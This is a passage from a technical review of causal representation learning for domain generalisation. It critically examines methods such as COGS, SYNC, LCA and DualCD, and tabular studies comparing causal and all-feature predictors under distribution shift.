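A variable stays if it lowers the other two terms of the loss by more than λ, whether or not it is a cause. In the accelerometer example, suppose the encoder has recovered both the effort C and the reading S, the two training wearers have gains of 1 and 0.8, and squared error replaces the classification loss. The table gives the lowest achievable loss for each choice of variables.

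| Variables kept | β = 10, λ = 0.6 | β = 100, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| C | 2.60 | 3.00 |
| S | 2.25 | 3.23 |
| C and S | 2.34 | 3.32 |

The best mask keeps S and discards C under the weaker penalties, but keeps only C under the stronger ones. Validation on the training wearers would wrongly favour the weaker penalties, because S alone has an average error of about 0.77 on those wearers, compared with 1 for C.

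The sparsity penalty can also drop a true cause that improves predictions only slightly in training. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) proves that predicting from only some of the causes does not always generalise.

### Environments from the discarded variables

The variables that the mask rejects should carry traces of particular people and devices, so COGS uses them to infer the environments. Wu and colleagues describe an unlabelled dataset of this kind as a mixture,

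P_train(X, Y) = Σ_i π_i P_i(X, Y)

in which hidden environment i contributes a share π_i of the data. In COGS the user chooses the number of environments, K, and the system keeps a prototype, or typical feature vector, for each one. A second convolutional network computes environment features from the discarded variables. COGS then

1. groups the environment features of all training windows into K clusters,
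2. moves each prototype part of the way towards a cluster centre, and
3. gives each window the label of the prototype it most resembles.

Three losses shape the environment features. A prototype loss pulls each window towards its own prototype and away from the others. A contrastive loss pulls together windows with the same inferred label and pushes apart windows with different labels. A cross-covariance penalty sums the squared covariances between the environment features and the features used for prediction. Minimising it reduces the information the two sets share, but it can remove only linear associations.

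Each training epoch has a prediction stage and an environment stage. The environment stage updates only the environment-feature network and the mask probabilities. Its loss includes the λ term but no classification loss, so the λ term pushes variables out of the mask, and the next prediction stage has to restore the ones needed for prediction. At test time, COGS runs only the encoder, the mask, the feature network and the classifier, so the environment stage adds no computation.

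The clusters reflect the values of the discarded variables, whereas the variance penalty needs groups in which their relation to the label differs. These are not always the same groups. In the Gaussian version of the accelerometer example, S has the same distribution whether the device is upright or upside down, so clustering on S cannot separate the two kinds of wearer. (A real device would probably give away its orientation through gravity.)

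Lin and colleagues' proof that pooled data cannot replace environment labels also applies here, because the clustering uses neither the order of the windows nor an auxiliary variable. COGS therefore has to assume that differences between environments show up as clusters in the discarded variables. Song and colleagues report a proof that the mask converges to the true causal graph under certain assumptions. Those assumptions would have to include either known environments or something like the clustering assumption.

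### Accuracy in held-out environments

Song and colleagues tested COGS on four public datasets from wearable sensors. USC-HAD, PAMAP and DSADS cover physical activities, and WESAD covers stress and emotion. They split each dataset into four environments and tested on each in turn after training on the other three. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | ERM | Best rival | COGS |
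|---|---|---|---|
| PAMAP | 48.62 | 56.59 (TTSO) | 60.68 |
| USC-HAD | 65.92 | 70.57 (AdaRNN) | 71.18 |
| WESAD | 47.41 | 56.58 (TTSO) | 59.04 |
| DSADS | 78.14 | 82.55 (DIFEX) | 83.91 |

COGS has the best average on every dataset and the highest accuracy in 11 of the 16 individual tests. It beats ERM by 5 to 12 points, and the best rival by only 0.6 to 4.1 points. TTSO, which uses a large language model, had no public code, so Song and colleagues wrote their own version.

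COGS makes its largest gain over ERM, 12 points, on PAMAP, where the baselines look weak. *Deconfounding Causal Inference through Two-Branch Framework with Early-Forking* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also tests on unseen people from this dataset. It reports about 77% for ERM and 81% for DIVERSIFY, compared with 49% and 51% in Song and colleagues' tests. The two groups' ERM scores are much closer on DSADS (80% and 78%) and USC-HAD (70% and 66%). Their set-ups may differ, so the scores cannot rank COGS against Xiong and colleagues' method. But the 12-point gain is hard to interpret when the same baseline scores 28 points higher elsewhere.

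### How much the mask contributes

An ablation adds the parts of COGS one at a time:

| Version | PAMAP | USC-HAD | WESAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 48.62 | 65.92 | 47.41 |
| + latent recovery | 53.75 | 66.69 | 50.37 |
| + causal selection | 55.88 | 67.41 | 51.96 |
| + inferred environments | 60.08 | 71.18 | 58.09 |

Causal selection, the step that motivates the method, adds only 0.7 to 2.1 points, while inferring the environments adds 3.8 to 6.1. The full-system figures for PAMAP and WESAD are also 0.6 and 0.95 points lower than in the main results, which is not negligible compared with the effect of causal selection.

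Even the small gain may not come from the mask, because the same step also introduces the variance penalty. In the main results, V-REx, which applies that penalty without a mask, scored 52.03% on PAMAP. This is 3.4 points above ERM, a larger gain than the whole selection step adds on that dataset. But on USC-HAD, V-REx did slightly worse than ERM.

The inferred environment labels worked better than the predefined ones the system used before the last step. One likely reason is that the predefined environments are coarse. Xiong and colleagues divide the 14 people in USC-HAD into three groups of four and one of two. Holding out one group for testing leaves three environments, which can rule out at most two environmental features by Rosenfeld and colleagues' count. Clustering could separate individual people or styles of movement, giving the variance penalty more environments to compare.

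If so, treating each person as an environment might work just as well. Xiong and colleagues point out that researchers usually know who wore the sensor, because they need to record it during data collection. The ablation doesn't include that comparison. It also omits a run with inferred environments but no mask, so it doesn't show whether causal selection helps once the environments are good.

### When the label causes the signal

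Song and colleagues define causal latent variables in the usual way, as direct causes of the target. In their example, a patient's blood oxygen level affects the risk of respiratory failure, while the hospital's ID is only correlated with that risk. In activity recognition, however, the target causes the measurements, since running produces the movements that the sensor records.

Jiang and Veitch (2022), in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, note that when the label causes the features, it has no causal parents among them, so a rule to predict only from its parents would select no features. Behnam and Wang (2025), in *Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning*, also treat this setting as needing its own methods. A mask that kept only the activity's causal parents would discard every variable, and the classifier could do no better than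 guess the most common activity. COGS classifies the 19 activities in DSADS with 84% accuracy, so its mask must be keeping effects of the activity.

One way to make the definition work is to treat the target as the label somebody wrote down. *Causal-based Time Series Domain Generalization for Vehicle Intention Prediction* (Hu, Tomizuka and colleagues, 2021) describes causal features as the ones humans use to label a driver's intention. Xiong and colleagues draw a similar diagram, in which the activity and the person jointly produce the signal but only the activity-related features determine the label. This makes sense if an annotator watches a video and writes "running", but not if an experimenter tells the participant to run, because then the label exists before the movement.

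A better reading is that the mask selects variables whose distribution given the activity is the same in every environment. By Bayes' rule,

P_e(Y | Z_c) ∝ P(Z_c | Y) · P_e(Y)

where Z_c stands for the selected variables. If P(Z_c | Y) is stable and each activity is equally common in every environment, the best prediction is stable too. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, found that invariant prediction can work in this situation. In one of their tasks they treated a film's genre as a cause of the words in its plot description, kept the genres balanced, and created misleading cues that reversed in the test data. IRM beat ERM with all three kinds of cue.

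The best prediction from a latent variable depends on how often each activity occurs, even if the variable's distribution given the activity is stable. Suppose that vigorous arm swings occur in 80% of running windows and 20% of walking windows for every wearer. If someone runs in half of the windows and walks in the rest, a vigorous swing means an 80% chance of running. If they run in only a tenth of the windows, the chance is 31%.

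The variance penalty can then count against a stable variable. The loss in an environment is a weighted average of the losses for each activity,

L_e = Σ_y P_e(y) · L(y)

so it is higher for people who spend more time on the activities that are hard to recognise. If the loss is 0.4 for running and 0.1 for walking, it averages 0.25 for the first person and 0.13 for the second, and COGS penalises the difference.

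The cross-covariance penalty has a related problem. In the causal model of Jiang and Veitch, stable and unstable features are independent given the label, but they can be correlated overall. Suppose that half of the windows show running, and that the strap is loose in 90% of the running windows and 10% of the others. A feature that detects running and one that detects a loose strap then have a covariance of 0.2 across all windows, so COGS would penalise them even though each is correct. Jiang and Veitch avoid this by first subtracting the unstable feature's average for each label, which brings the covariance in this example to zero.

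### Splitting the latent variables in advance

Two earlier systems use prior knowledge to assign roles to the hidden features in advance, instead of learning a mask. Hu and colleagues built one of them, CTSDG, to predict whether a vehicle will pass or yield to another, and based its causal graph on their knowledge of driving. In this graph, the drivers' styles and the vehicles' initial speeds and positions shape the causal features, while the road layout, speed limit and traffic rules shape the non-causal ones.

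CTSDG uses known environments, in this case different stretches of road. It draws together the causal features of examples with the same outcome but from different roads, and separates examples with different outcomes. In practice, it also looks for features that are stable given the label. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020) proves that an objective of this type generalises if the distribution of the causal features given the label is the same in every environment. On unseen parts of an American roundabout, CTSDG averaged 93.91% accuracy, against 90.54% for ERM. On a merging road in China, where the shift was larger, CTSDG averaged 82.97% and ERM 72.95%.

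In Causal-HMM, the label is a future disease, so latent variables can literally be its causes. *Causal Hidden Markov Model for Time Series Disease Forecasting* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses retinal images and clinical measurements from 507 primary-school pupils to predict which of them would have atrophy around the optic disc in sixth grade. The model has three groups of latent variables. The first produces the clinical measurements, the second captures other signs of the disease in the image, and the third covers everything else. The model reconstructs the image from all three groups but predicts the disease from only the first two.

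To test the split, Li and colleagues changed the sex ratio, because sex is associated with the disease in their data. The training and validation sets had two boys for every three girls, and the test set had three boys for every girl. Accuracy rose from 67.9% in validation to 71.5% in the test for a classifier trained on the disease-related variables, and fell from 65.3% to 62.8% for one trained on the remaining variables. Both changes are in the expected directions, but either could easily be due to chance, since the validation set had only 100 pupils and the test set 107.

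Removing the separation between the groups lowered the full model's test accuracy from 71.9% to 70.9%, a difference about as small as the effect of causal selection in COGS. The effect on ranking was larger, with a drop from 79.6% to 75.5% in the probability that the model gives a pupil who will develop the disease a higher score than one who will not.

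## Causal factors that change over time

Most methods so far keep a feature only if its relation to the target is the same in every environment. Some researchers think this discards too much, because a cause can change in strength and still be a cause. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal et al., 2026) gives the example of a patient who becomes resistant to a drug through continued use. Suppose a standard dose lowers the patient's blood pressure by 10 points in the first month, and by 9, 8 and 7 points in the next three. The dose is a cause in every month, but an invariance test with months as environments would reject it. A model with a single fixed effect would estimate the average, 8.5 points, but the true effect in the fifth month would be 6 if the trend continues. The doctor may also raise the dose over time, so that the distribution of the cause changes along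 with its effect.

Measuring resistance would make the relation stable again, because the same dose has the same effect at the same level of resistance. A drifting mechanism can therefore often be described as a fixed mechanism with a hidden cause that changes over time. If that cause changes in a regular way, a model might learn the pattern and extrapolate it.

This idea suits evolving environments, meaning successive periods that change according to some pattern. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Enhancing Evolving Domain Generalization through Dynamic Latent Representations* that invariant features alone are not enough in such environments. They also find that invariant and evolving features are hard to learn in one model because the two conflict. Invariance methods rely on the target's equation staying fixed. Barboza and colleagues call a change in that equation "target drift".

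### SYNC's causal model

He, Li and colleagues (2025) built SYNC for evolving environments, in *Learning Time-Aware Causal Representation for Model Generalization in Evolving Domains*. Their causal model divides the latent variables in two ways, into causal (C) and spurious (S), and into static (st) and dynamic (dy). It also has a drift factor, D:

X := f( C_st, S_st, C_dy, S_dy, noise )

Y := h( C_st, C_dy, D, noise )

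One dataset comes from traffic cameras, and the task is to say whether an image contains a vehicle. In a recording made over decades, the basic shape of a car could be a static causal factor and its styling a dynamic one. Lighting is a spurious factor, but most images with vehicles were taken during the day, so a model can do well in training by checking whether it is light.

The function h is fixed, so the target's mechanism changes only through D, which plays the same role as resistance to the drug. In the model, D and the dynamic factors share a time-varying source, so lighting carries information about D. Lighting can therefore help predict Y even when the predictor has every causal factor as input, and it becomes irrelevant only when the predictor also has D. This assumes there are no other hidden variables.

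### How SYNC learns each factor

SYNC is a variational autoencoder with separate encoders for static and dynamic factors. The dynamic encoder is a recurrent network with a memory of earlier periods, and a second recurrent network infers D from the labels. As in COGS, masks select the causal dimensions, but SYNC fixes the share of dimensions kept at 60%.

The objectives use mutual information. I(A; B) measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B, and I(A; B | Y) measures the same thing among examples with the same label. Besides the reconstruction and classification losses, SYNC has three aims:

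- Minimise I(static; dynamic), so that the two groups hold different information.
- Maximise I(C_st at time t; C_st at time t−1 | Y), to find causal features that persist from one period to the next.
- Maximise I(C_dy; C_st | Y) within each period, to find the dynamic causal features.

The last objective uses the static causes to find dynamic ones, which persistence cannot reveal. This might work because two independent causes become dependent once their common effect is known. Suppose an alarm sounds exactly when there is smoke or heat. If it is sounding and there is no smoke, there must be heat. If smoke and heat occur independently, each half the time, their mutual information is zero overall but 0.25 bits when the alarm sounds.

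For a fixed value of D, a dynamic spurious factor is related to the static causes only through the dynamic causes, so it cannot carry more information about the static causes than the dynamic causes do together. This supports using the anchor, provided the model has first found the right static causes.

Mutual information is expensive to calculate, so SYNC approximates the last two objectives with a supervised contrastive loss. For each example, it picks one other example with the same label and several with different labels, and maximises

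log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / ( exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ) ) ]

where s⁺ is the cosine similarity to the example with the same label, each s⁻ is the similarity to one with a different label, and τ is a constant. For static features, the comparison examples come from the previous period. For dynamic features, the comparison is with the static causal features of other examples in the same period.

This loss does not measure the conditional information in the objectives. A feature that copied the label would have zero conditional mutual information, since knowing the label leaves no uncertainty about the feature, but it would score perfectly on the contrastive loss. In practice, SYNC rewards features that separate the classes in the same way over time, whether or not they are causes.

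### SYNC's results

He et al. used the earliest half of the periods for training, the next sixth for model selection and the last third for testing. The table shows average accuracy in per cent. SDE-EDG also models drift over time but has no causal component.

| Dataset | ERM | IRM | SDE-EDG | SYNC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle (synthetic) | 49.9 | 51.3 | 81.5 | 84.7 |
| Sine (synthetic) | 63.0 | 63.2 | 72.2 | 76.1 |
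| Rotated digits | 43.6 | 39.0 | 52.6 | 50.8 |
| School portraits, 1905–2013 | 87.8 | 85.4 | 89.6 | 90.8 |
| Traffic cameras | 66.3 | 60.6 | 71.3 | 72.2 |
| Power supply | 71.0 | 70.8 | 70.8 | 71.7 |
| Online news | 65.9 | 64.5 | 65.6 | 65.6 |
| Average | 63.9 | 62.1 | 71.9 | 73.1 |

SYNC has a higher average than any of the 20 methods it was compared with, but its lead over ERM comes mostly from the first three datasets, whose creators built in the drift. The lead averages 18 points on those three and 2.3 points on the other four. On the power-supply data, the closest of the seven to a conventional time series, the lead is 0.7 points.

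SDE-EDG, which models drift but not causes, gets most of SYNC's improvement, so modelling drift seems to matter more than modelling causes. SYNC's advantage is clearer in the worst test period, where its accuracy averages 63.4%, compared with 58.1% for the best rival and 51.9% for ERM.

In an ablation on the rotated digits, the sequential model without the extra losses reached 44.1%, hardly better than ERM. Separating static from dynamic features raised this to 45.7%. Adding the static causal loss gave 48.7%, adding the dynamic one instead gave 49.2%, and using both gave 50.8%. The static loss helped more in the worst period, which fits the idea that static causes provide a stable base.

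However, these losses probably did not help by removing spurious features. Every digit in a given period has the same rotation, so the angle gives no clue to which digit it is. More likely, the contrastive losses gave images of the same digit similar representations at different angles. The ablation also does not remove D on its own, so the value of modelling a drifting mechanism remains unknown.

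### DyCVAE, an earlier version of the idea

In 2023, Zhang, Wang and colleagues proposed a simpler model in *DyCVAE*. It has three groups of latent variables, which it assumes are independent: dynamic causal, dynamic non-causal and static non-causal. Only the first group predicts the target. DyCVAE has no static causes and no drift factor, so the causes can change over time but their effect on the target cannot.

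Zhang and colleagues tested DyCVAE on three WOODS datasets and chose models using only the training environments. On videos of sign language, DyCVAE reached 62.0%, against 58.2% for the best competing method and 48.8% for ERM. The other two datasets are two-class tasks with a cue that is usually right in training but wrong 90% of the time in testing. Guessing would score 50%, and a model that relies entirely on the cue would score about 10%. DyCVAE scored 9.6% and 11.0%. The 11.0% was the best result of any method, but it still means that the "causal" features consisted almost entirely of the spurious cue.

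### Adaptation with unlabelled target data

SYNC and DyCVAE train without any data from the test environment. Unlabelled recordings from that environment are sometimes available in advance, for example when a hospital has installed a new monitor but nobody has annotated its output. *Time Series Domain Adaptation via Latent Invariant Causal Mechanism* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents Latent Causality Alignment (LCA), a method designed for this situation.

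LCA assumes a weaker form of invariance, in which the same causal links connect the latent variables in both environments but the strengths of those links may differ. In the paper's example, a walking person and a walking monster look nothing alike, but the joints in each body influence one another in the same pattern.

The encoder, learned transition prior and identifiability condition closely resemble TDRL's. As in IDOL, a sparsity penalty acts on the derivatives of the inverse transition function, which measure the strength of each link. To align the graphs, the method counts a link as present if its strength exceeds a threshold, and penalises only links that are present in one environment but absent from the other. With a threshold of 0.1, a link with a strength of 0.8 in the source and 0.5 in the target incurs no penalty, but a link with a strength of 0.02 in the source and 0.3 in the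 target is penalised, and training pushes the target's value down towards the source's.

For classification, LCA also assumes that the latent variables determine the label in the same way in both environments, so it does not allow target drift. The theory is less consistent for forecasting, where the target consists of future observations. These depend on the changing link strengths, but the derivation still treats the target's distribution given the latent variables as fixed.

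Cai and colleagues tested LCA on five benchmarks for forecasting, two for activity recognition and one for video classification. The next table gives squared errors on four of the forecasting datasets, averaged over all pairs of source and target. The non-causal baselines are recent forecasting models, to which they added a component that trains the models to produce features that don't reveal the environment. GCA is an earlier method that aligns causal graphs between the observed channels.

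| Dataset | GCA | Best non-causal rival | LCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate (PPG-DaLiA) | 0.811 | 0.637 (TimeMixer) | 0.614 |
| Human motion | 0.217 | 0.085 (TimeMixer) | 0.069 |
| Transformer temperature (ETT) | 0.562 | 0.364 (iTransformer) | 0.271 |
| Traffic speed (PEMS) | 0.477 | 0.304 (SegRNN) | 0.242 |

LCA's error is 4% lower than that of the best non-causal method on the heart-rate data and 18–26% lower on the others. Its F1 score averages 0.95 and 0.92 on the two activity datasets, about 0.06 above the best competing method on each. Its accuracy on video is 94.3%, compared with 93.4% for the previous best method.

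These gains are substantial, but aligning causal graphs does not by itself make a good forecaster. GCA also aligns them, and every non-causal model in the table outperforms it by a wide margin. Removing the alignment term from LCA on the forecasting data, where the gains are largest, would show how much it contributes. Cai and colleagues report an ablation only for video, where every part of the loss, including the alignment term, improved accuracy.

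### Environments that arrive one after another

A model may also receive labelled data from one new environment at a time and be unable to keep the old data. Neural networks then tend to lose accuracy on earlier environments, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Liu, Jing and colleagues (2026) address it with DualCD, in *We Need a More Robust Classifier*. In their example, a model learns to recognise running from older adults, whose steps are slow, and later learns walking from younger people with a similar step rate. It may then classify the older runners as walkers.

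DualCD takes a different view of change from SYNC. The model keeps learning, but the causal features are supposed to stay the same, such as the periodic acceleration in running. Step rate and stride length count as spurious. A mask divides each feature vector into a causal part and a spurious part, which add up to the original. Training then creates two kinds of artificial example, both of which keep the original label:

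- the causal part plus the spurious part of another window from the same class
- the causal part plus the causal part of a window from a different class

Neither swapping the spurious parts of windows nor adding their causal parts together is a convincing test of causality. If all the older runners take slow steps, swapping spurious parts among them never separates slow steps from running. Adding causal parts produces contradictory labels, because the sum for a running window and a walking window is the same in either order, but its label is "running" or "walking" depending on which window came first. A classifier can do no better than give each label a probability of one half. This resembles mixing examples from different classes, a common way to make classifiers less overconfident.

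DualCD works well in practice. On two activity datasets and two sleep datasets, each with nine or ten environments, its average accuracy was 73–86%, which is 2.5 to 4.6 percentage points above the best competing method for this task and 2.9 to 6.0 points above the same network without DualCD. It also showed less forgetting than either of them.

Liu and colleagues also compared the features for one activity across ten environments. A simple linear model's features differed more between environments with DualCD than without it. This is odd for features meant to be invariant, but it fits the view that useful features can change from one environment to the next.

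### Tracking the wrong pattern

A model that can follow changes in a cause's effect can also follow changes in a spurious association. Barboza and colleagues make this point about confounders, the common causes of a feature and the target. If a confounder is unobserved, the model may adapt to a shift in the spurious correlation rather than to a change in the target's mechanism.

They use the example of a treatment that doctors give mainly to severe cases. Suppose it raises the chance of recovery from 80% to 90% in mild cases and from 30% to 40% in severe ones, and that doctors treat 20% of mild cases and 80% of severe ones. When a fifth of the patients are severe cases, 65% of treated patients recover, compared with 77% of untreated ones. When half are severe cases, the figures are 50% and 70%. In a model without data on severity, the treatment would appear harmful and increasingly so, although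 its effect has not changed.

Drift also weakens the evidence that invariance methods rely on. If real causes can change in strength, an unstable relation to the target no longer suggests that a feature is not a cause, so some other criterion is needed to identify the causes.

He and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier methods for evolving environments, and offer SYNC's causal losses as the solution. They prove that minimising the full loss gives the best causal predictor for each period, assuming that there are no hidden confounders and that causal factors resemble each other more than they resemble spurious ones. They consider the second assumption generally easy to meet.

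In the traffic-camera example, however, lighting could also satisfy the contrastive loss. If most vehicles appear in daylight in every training period, images with vehicles have similar lighting from one period to the next, and images without vehicles tend to be darker. Maps from He and colleagues of the image regions the network relies on do show SYNC focusing more on the vehicles than an earlier method does. A stronger test would reverse the link between lighting and vehicles in the test periods, as DyCVAE's tests did with misleading cues.

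*Beyond Invariance* (2026) raises the related objection that such methods do not establish how each factor changes or whether the change affects the prediction. Its method measures both for every factor, then selects which shifts to suppress and which to preserve.

### What extrapolation has to assume

Even if a model has found the right causes, past data do not determine how those causes will change. In the drug example, a straight line through the four monthly effects predicts an effect of 6 points in month five and 1 point in month ten. But if resistance levels off after month four, the effect stays at 7 points. In month ten, the fixed estimate of 8.5 would then be 1.5 points too high, and the straight line's prediction would be 6 points too low.

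SYNC assumes that the rule by which its dynamic and drift factors change stays the same after training. It has to learn that rule from 10 to 19 training periods, each of which shows only one stage of the drift. During testing, the dynamic encoder can update itself from new unlabelled inputs, but the model predicts the drift factors from the learned rule alone, so errors in the predicted mechanism go uncorrected.

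On the rotated digits, SYNC's accuracy fell from 65.1% in the first test period to 46.6% in the last, and its lead over ERM shrank from 8.3 to 3.0 percentage points. When He and colleagues made the drift abrupt in a version of the Circle data, SYNC averaged 66.7% accuracy, slightly below the 68.7% of a non-causal method, although SYNC's worst-period accuracy was higher.

In *Learning Robust Spectral Dynamics for Temporal Domain Generalization*, Yu, Lu and colleagues criticize most methods of this kind for assuming smooth, incremental change. Real drift can also be periodic or irregular. A periodic pattern is predictable only if the training data cover enough of the cycle. For example, a model trained on data from January to September has no data on how December differs.

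*TRACE* (2026) instead explicitly assumes that every state of a mechanism is a weighted average of a limited number of basic mechanisms. The model learns each basic mechanism from an environment where that mechanism operates alone, then estimates the weights as they change. It can therefore represent intermediate states it has never seen, but not states outside the range of the basic mechanisms. For example, if the basic mechanisms were dose effects of 10 and 7 points, no weighted average of them could give an effect of 6.

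All of these approaches also need the set of causes to stay the same. Barboza and colleagues describe a product whose demand depends only on its price until a new policy makes a tax matter as well. Nothing in the earlier data would indicate how strongly demand responds to the tax.

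## The case for using every predictive feature

The methods described so far, including those that let a cause change in strength, try to stop a model from relying on spurious features. Sceptics think this usually loses more accuracy than it saves. They argue that non-causal features contain predictive information the causes lack, that many of these features are stable in practice, and that the causes are often unmeasured or noisy. If they are right, ordinary ERM is usually the better choice.

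### How large a shift has to be

The accelerometer example shows how far a spurious relation has to move before leaving it out pays off. The all-feature predictor that ERM learns at a gain of 1, (C + S)/2, has a test error at gain g of

(1 − g)²/4 + (2 − g)²/4 + 1/4 = (2g² − 6g + 6)/4

The error of C alone is 1 at every gain. The two are equal when g² − 3g + 1 = 0, which gives g ≈ 0.38 or g ≈ 2.62. As the gain falls from 1, then, the causal predictor wins only after the sensor has lost about 62% of its sensitivity. (It also wins if the gain rises above 2.62.)

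The frequency of large shifts also matters. Suppose a share q of new wearers put the device on upside down, so that g = −1, and the rest wear it normally. The all-feature predictor's average error is then 0.5(1 − q) + 3.5q, which is below 1 if fewer than one wearer in six has the device upside down. In that case, keeping S lowers the average error, although someone who cares most about the worst-off wearer would still drop it.

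Noise in the causes further strengthens the sceptics' case, as Machlanski and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the model receives effort only as a measurement with added noise of variance 1. The best predictor from that measurement alone has an error of 1.5, while adding S reduces the training error to 0.6. The gain now has to fall below about 0.28 before dropping S is worthwhile.

### A test on 16 prediction tasks

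In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) studied whether real shifts are this large, using 16 classification tasks with tabular data. Each row in such data describes, for example, a person or a hospital stay, and each column is a named feature. Fourteen of the tasks come from TableShift, a benchmark for distribution shift.

Because the columns have names, Nastl and Hardt could sort them by consulting published research, government sources and a doctor. They used three labels:

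- A causal feature almost certainly affects the target, and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue for.
- The arguably causal features include all the causal ones, plus features that the target may also affect and features whose effect is plausible but uncertain.
- An anti-causal feature is almost certainly an effect of the target.

For diabetes, the causal features are sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Obesity and diet are only arguably causal, because a diagnosis can change how people eat and insulin can make them gain weight. High blood pressure and heart disease are anti-causal. The table gives the size of each set for five of the tasks.

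| Task | Held-out environment | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | New England | 4 | 15 | 23 |
| Voting | The US South | 8 | 36 | 54 |
| Diabetes | Racial groups other than white | 4 | 17 | 25 |
| Correct answer in an online learning tool (ASSISTments) | Other schools | 9 | 13 | 15 |
| Death in hospital | Patients insured by Medicare | 5 | 1,445 | 7,491 |

They trained 12 to 23 kinds of model on each set, from boosted decision trees to neural networks, with 50 hyperparameter settings for each. They selected models using only validation data from the training environments. The main results required training about 42,000 models.

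On all 16 tasks, the full set of features had the highest accuracy, within the margin of error, in both the training and held-out environments. The arguably causal set did at least as well as the causal set on every task.

The drop in accuracy in a new environment was also significantly smaller with all features than with causal features on seven tasks. This comparison matters because the causal argument is more about stability than accuracy, and a causal predictor could be less accurate everywhere but still lose less accuracy in a new environment. Causal features had the smaller drop only for death in hospital, where the model simply predicted the most common outcome.

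A feature that is useless or harmful alone can still help when combined with others. On the five tasks that have anti-causal features, those features alone did no better than a constant guess in the training environments, and on two tasks they did extremely badly in the new environment. Yet adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new environment on all five tasks.

### How little the causal lists contain

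The strict causal lists are a weak test of the causal view. The list for predicting income contains age, sex, race and place of birth, but omits occupation and working hours. On seven of the 16 tasks, models with only causal features did little more than predict the majority label. The arguably causal set is a fairer test, and on 15 tasks its drop in accuracy was indistinguishable from that of the full set.

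*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up presented at ICLR 2026, gives average figures for this comparison. It uses Nastl and Hardt's lists on eight of the TableShift datasets and averages over five random hyperparameter settings. The table shows percentage accuracy in the held-out environments. Group DRO minimises the error in the worst training environment.

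| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| V-REx | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

Adding the arguably causal features to the causal ones gains between 1.8 and 6.9 points. Adding all the remaining features helps two methods and hurts three, and gains only 0.3 points for boosted trees, the most accurate method. So most of the advantage of a large feature set comes from including more possible causes, and the clearly non-causal features add little on average. But the target may affect some of the arguably causal features, such as obesity in the diabetes task, so some of their advantage may come from effects of the target.

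### Causal algorithms did not help

An expert's list could be wrong, so Nastl and Hardt also used algorithms to look for stable or causal features. They tested IRM, V-REx and three other causal learning methods on the eight tasks with enough training environments. None beat standard models trained on the arguably causal features. Most performed somewhere between standard models trained on the causal features and those trained on the arguably causal features, which could mean that the methods found similar features or that they predicted poorly.

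Algorithms that search for causes rarely returned any. ICP returned causes on one of six tasks, and the PC algorithm, which infers causal links from conditional independences, did so on four of 14. For diabetes, PC selected high blood pressure, which Nastl and Hardt classify as an effect. A later method did somewhat better at finding causes. *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) compares a rule-learning method with and without a test for invariance on six of these datasets. With ten features allowed, the version with the test selected more of the listed causes on four datasets. The paper also notes that using only causal variables reduces accuracy, so the benefit may be in understanding a system rather than predicting it.

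Nastl and Hardt then checked whether their result depended on how they had classified the features. They removed causal features one at a time, added features to the arguably causal set one at a time, and tried 500 random subsets on each of 14 tasks. No subset clearly beat the full set except on ASSISTments, where leaving out the skill a question tests (such as rounding) improved accuracy at new schools.

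That exception does not favour causal selection, because the skill is one of the most obvious causes in the study. The mix of skills differs greatly between schools. This should be harmless if the relation between skill and success is fixed and the model has enough data to learn it, but the model's estimates may be poor for skills that few pupils in the training schools practised.

### Features that stand in for hidden causes

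Nastl and Hardt also removed the non-causal features one at a time to see which ones mattered. Marital status and employer health insurance helped predict income in a new region. The state of residence helped predict high blood pressure, and the hospital helped predict sepsis. Each of these features carries information about a person's circumstances that the data do not record, though none is an obvious direct cause. They play the same role as S in the earlier example, where S absorbed most of the change in the hidden cause H.

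In one of Reddy and colleagues' simulations, Y depends on X and on a hidden variable U, whose mean differs between environments. Y rises with X within every environment, but a regression on the pooled data gives a negative slope. IRM and V-REx make a similar mistake. Adding summary statistics of X for each environment, such as the mean and quantiles, to the regression makes the slope positive, and adding a feature caused by U reduces the error further. The summary statistics need no labels, so a model could compute them from a batch of inputs in a new environment.

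Their theory goes further, and it is less convincing. Write φ for the features a model computes, Ŷ for its prediction and E for the environment. With I again standing for mutual information, their decomposition is equivalent to

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(φ; Y | E) + [ I(φ; E) − I(φ; E | Y) ] − I(φ; Y | Ŷ)

The first term measures how informative the features are within an environment, and the last measures the information in the features that the prediction fails to use. Reddy and colleagues argue that the bracket is zero when a hidden variable affects both X and Y, as long as X contains only causes or only effects. In that case, a model should learn what is informative within each environment instead of looking for one invariant relation.

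But the bracket can be nonzero. Suppose two environments are equally common, U is 0 in one and 1 in the other, and X matches U 90% of the time. If X and U agree, Y equals their shared value. Otherwise, Y is 0 or 1 with equal probability. X then carries 0.53 bits of information about the environment, but only 0.004 bits once Y is known, so the bracket is about 0.53.

Their evidence that hidden confounding is common has a similar weakness. They estimate four kinds of shift in each dataset and find all of them, but a change in the target's own mechanism could produce the same pattern. The estimates also conflict with one another. By the chain rule for mutual information,

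I(Y; E | X) = I(Y; E) + I(X; E | Y) − I(X; E)

For hospital readmission, their estimates of the terms on the right sum to 0.078 (0.068 + 0.107 − 0.097), but their direct estimate of the left side is 2.03. A value of 2.03 is impossible for a yes-or-no target, which carries at most one bit.

Despite these problems, the simulation and the removal tests both support the practical advice to include proxies for hidden causes. This advice doesn't really count against causal thinking, because the proxies help by compensating for a missing cause.

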